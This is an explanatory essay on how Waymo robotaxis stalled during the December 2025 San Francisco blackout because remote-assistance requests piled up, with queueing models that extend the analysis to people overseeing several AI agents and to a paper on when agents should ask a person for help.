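During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, some driverless taxis waited so long for remote staff to answer their requests for help that they blocked traffic, because too many cars needed help at once. Unlike the driver of a Level 3 car, who may be asleep when the car requests a takeover, remote staff are awake, at their screens and paid to answer.

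### Dark traffic lights

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city that Saturday, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars driving in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. That figure comes from Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of two state agencies that regulate robotaxis.

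Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. When a car's software has low confidence that it should proceed, the car may send a confirmation request to remote staff, and it then waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages.

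Some traffic lights were out by noon, but Waymo's cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., the number of requests from the cars to staff rose far above normal, and staff took longer to answer. The filing contains no explanation of why the surge came so late. The sun sets just before five in San Francisco at that time of year, so darkness or evening traffic may have made the junctions harder to judge. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

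The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The commission defines these as stops in which a car can't proceed without outside help, but over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates how much trouble the cars had at dark traffic lights. Waymo had first declined to give the number, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

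Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. This could have slowed contact between the cars and the staff, but Waymo's own explanation is the backlog of requests.

### On hold to Waymo

The city's records are incomplete because its staff had more urgent work than documenting robotaxis. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing on behalf of the city's transport, fire, police and emergency departments, counts 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides. Cars remain on the streets after the service is suspended because they still have to park or return to a depot, possibly through more junctions where the traffic lights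 are out.

At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out for an address near 7th Street, and a stalled Waymo car blocked its way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and a dispatcher who called the hotline about it was still on hold at 5:53, at least eight minutes after calling. A third stalled car held up a public transport vehicle for 41 minutes.

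The hotline was meant for escalating problems that remote staff hadn't solved. Dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m., and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo told a city hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. Escalating to a second channel doesn't help much if the same emergency overwhelms both. In the end the mayor contacted Waymo directly.

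Waiting at a junction until somebody confirms that it's safe is a cautious default for a single car, but it becomes more dangerous for everyone else with each extra car that waits. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. This is hard if they treat each car's request separately.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. That seems fair, because the cars requested human help in uncertain situations, as their designers intended, but the company had too few people ready to respond.

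### Why enough staff became too few

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators in March for about 3,000 cars across the country, or about one for every 43 cars. On an ordinary day, this can be plenty.

Suppose 800 cars each need help once every four hours on average, and each request takes half a minute to answer. The cars then make 3.3 requests a minute, and five people can answer ten. Those people are busy only a third of the time, and about 97% of requests get attention immediately. If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, requests rarely bunch together, and a minute with 20 or more would come about once in 4,000 years.

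Then the traffic lights fail, and every moving car needs help once every 40 minutes. Now the first minute brings 20 requests, and so does the second, because the cars share the same problem. A car that is already waiting doesn't ask again, so the queue grows more slowly as it gets longer. If W is the number of cars waiting after t minutes,

dW/dt = (800 − W)/40 − 10, so W(t) = 400 × (1 − e^(−t/40)).

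| Minutes since the lights failed | Cars waiting | Wait for a car that asks now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 211 | 21 minutes |
| 55 | 299 | 30 minutes |
| Several hours | 400 | 40 minutes |

Half the fleet ends up stuck, even though the staff keep answering ten requests a minute. A louder alert wouldn't help, because the staff already know about the requests and have no time to look at them. On real streets, probably even more cars would get stuck than the formula suggests, since stopped cars cause traffic jams and other cars in those jams may need help too.

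Ten people could just about keep up with the blackout, but on an ordinary day they would be idle five sixths of the time, so a company that sets its staffing by average demand would not hire them. Halving the number of requests, for example by letting the cars cross more of the simpler junctions without asking, would do as much good. Parking the cars early also helps. If the company has every moving car park without help after ten minutes, the staff can clear the 88 waiting requests in about nine minutes. If it waits 55 minutes, roughly the time between Waymo's surge and its suspension of service, clearing the queue takes half an hour.

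### What changed afterwards

Waymo's fixes are similar. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so the company can respond sooner. Staff can mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The company also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but at the March hearing it couldn't say how many people it had added.

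The regional marking is the most promising of these, since one decision by staff can replace hundreds of separate confirmations. But it works only when Waymo has prepared for whatever is causing the requests. An earthquake would also leave rubble and broken roads, and requests about those would be justified. In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Koopman said regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake.

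The city made a similar request to the state, asking that companies write emergency plans that suit the size of their fleets, consult local agencies about the plans and test them in exercises. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues to address in the current rulemaking.

A separate California law from 2024 gave companies until 1 July 2026 to staff a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. A single test call on a quiet day would show little about whether companies could answer that quickly during a blackout, so an inspector would need to place dozens of calls at once.

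Three days after that deadline, Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, and the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis out of first responders' way. In August the commission approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026). Waymo plans to expand gradually, but a larger fleet will make more requests in the next emergency.

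### One person with several agents

An office worker with six agents has a smaller version of the same problem. If her company's sign-in system logs everyone out at noon, all six may need her to sign them back in at 12:01. Her absence is also a common cause, because a single meeting delays her answers to all six.

Most people don't yet run many AI agents at once. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) counted how many agents each Codex user had working at the same time during a week in June 2026. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had more than one, and most of the rest peaked at two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% stuck to one at a time, and nearly 29% had five or more at some point. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use of Codex and know it well, so their habits may show how others will work later, or they may just be unusual.

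These figures count only agents that were working. To measure running time, the researchers removed gaps of more than 30 minutes, because such gaps often meant that an agent was paused or needed the user.

A study of Anthropic's employees comes closer to measuring the waiting. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, counting only agents that employees interact with. They call human attention the bottleneck, and even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports from the study that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings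 than a year earlier, which probably adds to the delays.

Not all of that waiting is a failure of oversight, since some agents have presumably finished their work and are waiting for a new instruction. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, but that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. An idle agent does much less harm than a car stalled in front of an ambulance.

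Anthropic's employees have responded by building tools that show what their agents are doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* describes some of these as ways to triage competing requests. A person looking at a list of waiting agents still has to decide which one to answer first.

### A model of shared attention

*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, from October 2026, tries to work out how agents should share one person's attention. In its model, each agent has one task with a missing piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. The task may also include work that doesn't depend on this information, such as adding up each supplier's costs. Time passes in periods, and each period goes as follows:

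1. The software that coordinates the agents decides whether to send the person a new question.
2. She is available with probability a. If she is, she answers at most one of the waiting questions.
3. Each agent searches old records for its missing information, continues with its other work, or waits.

An agent can keep searching after asking a question, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The software tries to minimise the combined burden of delays, searches, interruptions and the person's time, and it counts delays more heavily on urgent tasks.

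Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. Let p be the chance that the records contain the answer, and α the chance that a single search finds it if it's there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the chance of success is 30% on the first search, 21% on the second and 14% on the third. Eventually the agent does better by relying on the person.

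How long she takes to answer depends on a and on the queue. Suppose a = 0.2 and three agents ask at the same moment, and none of the answers are in the records. The expected wait is 1/a = 5 periods for the first answer, counting the period in which it arrives, 10 for the second and 15 for the third. If a period is ten minutes, the third agent waits two and a half hours on average, even though she never spends more than ten minutes on a question.

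The queue does more harm when responses have a deadline. If all three agents need an answer within five periods, the first has a 67% chance of getting one in time, the second 26% and the third 6%.

### Which question to answer first

Answering the most urgent question first isn't always best. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* gives an example in which a person is always available and can answer one question per period. The penalty for each period of delay is 4 for task A, 1 for task B and 0.5 for task C. One search has a 75% chance of finding A's answer and a 10% chance of finding B's, but only the person can answer C.

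| Total expected cost | Only A and B waiting | A, B and C waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A first | 6.100 | 7.650 |
| Answer B first | 6.135 | 7.360 |

With only tasks A and B, the person should answer A first because it is urgent. Once C is added, she should answer B before A, although neither task has changed. If she answers B while A's agent searches, A will probably resolve itself, and she can then turn to C. If she starts with A, she will probably have to handle both B and C afterwards.

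The paper uses this example to prove that no ranking that scores each task separately is always optimal. The same is likely true of stalled cars, where the best one to release may be an empty car that is blocking four others. But in the example, the wrong order is less than 1% worse than the best one with two tasks and about 4% worse with three, so a simple ranking may often be good enough.

The model also gives a reason not to judge agents by how rarely they ask. In another of the paper's examples, the person is available half the time, and a single search has a 50% chance of finding the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, so she answers in half of cases. An agent with other work should ask at once and keep working while it waits. She then answers in 75% of cases, but the task is delayed less.

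Letting agents withdraw questions also makes asking early less wasteful, so it can reduce the overall burden even if the person answers more questions. Waymo's cars waited until staff dealt with their requests. In principle, a car could withdraw its request if the traffic light came back on, which would shorten the queue for the other cars. It shouldn't withdraw a request just because the wait is long.

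### How much coordination saves

Finding the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows, so the paper proposes a shortcut called the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates what each task would cost if it had the person to itself, and what each pair of tasks would cost if the two shared her. The price of sharing her between tasks i and j is

Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ,

where Vᵢⱼ is the pair's lowest expected cost and Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the costs of the separate tasks. Adding the prices for all pairs to the separate costs gives an estimate for the whole set. In each period, the software chooses the actions with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost.

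In the simplest case, both agents have finished their other work and only the person can help. If delaying the two tasks costs 4 and 1 per period and a = 0.2, the less urgent task waits five extra periods, so the price of sharing is 1 × 5 = 5. Charging this price makes an agent account for the time its question takes from the others, which it would otherwise ignore.

The researchers tested the policy on 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks. On average, its cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible. That was 18% lower than the cost of always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than that of searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than that of asking in random order.

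Those three rules are fairly crude, though. The researchers also compared the policy with a more sensible one that weighs searching against asking for each agent but ignores the queue. Compared with that policy, the saving was only 1.1% on average, though it reached 12% with 48 tasks. For someone with three or four agents, most of the benefit therefore comes from each agent judging well when to search and when to ask. Coordinating the agents matters more in a large group, where the queue is longer.

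A smaller test used language-model agents on purchasing tasks, with a scripted person who always gave the right answer. When searches were expensive, the policy saved 11% compared with the same alternative if the person was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the person was always available. The 11% is a rough figure because it comes from only ten sets of tasks and the results varied widely.

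### Meetings and shared causes

In the model, the person's availability in one ten-minute period doesn't affect her availability in the next. But real absences last for several periods in a row. If she is in a meeting now, she will probably still be in it ten minutes from now, and if she has gone to bed, the agents will get no answer for the next seven hours.

Suppose she is still available a fifth of the time, but in a repeating cycle of 10 periods at her desk followed by 40 away. Three agents ask at a random moment, and she answers them in order.

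| | Independent availability | Blocks of 10 and 40 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first answer | 5 periods | 17.4 periods |
| Average wait for the third answer | 15 periods | 21 periods |
| First answer arrives within 5 periods | 67% | 28% |
| Third answer arrives within 5 periods | 6% | 20% |

The first answer takes more than three times as long as the model predicts. But being third in the queue adds much less delay than predicted, because she can answer several questions in a row once she is back at her desk. Software that assumed independent availability would overestimate the delay from the queue and underestimate the delay from the meeting.

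It could do better by using her calendar, and Friday was already using calendars in 2000. If the agent expects to need her in the next hour, it should ask before the meeting starts, and it should have any remaining questions ready when she returns. The paper suggests something similar for future work. It also reports that underestimating the person's availability by 0.2 made its policy perform up to 10% worse than the best possible policy, but less than 1% worse on average.

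The model also assumes, for simplicity, that each agent's search succeeds or fails independently of the others. Say four agents each have a 70% chance of finding what they need in the company's records. On average, 1.2 of them will need the person, and the chance that all four will is 0.8%. But if the records system goes down, all four need her at once, and with a = 0.2 the last one waits 20 periods on average. As in the San Francisco blackout, the requests arrive together, and the average number of agents needing help doesn't reveal that risk.

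Questions with a common cause may have a common answer, but in the model each answer settles only one task. If six agents have lost their sign-in, the user may be able to restore it for all of them at once, provided the software combines their requests into one question. Waymo's blackout marking similarly applies one answer to many cars. A mistake in a shared answer can affect every agent or car that uses it. During the blackout, police officers were directing traffic at some junctions, where a car could have been wrong to treat the dark light as an ordinary four-way stop.
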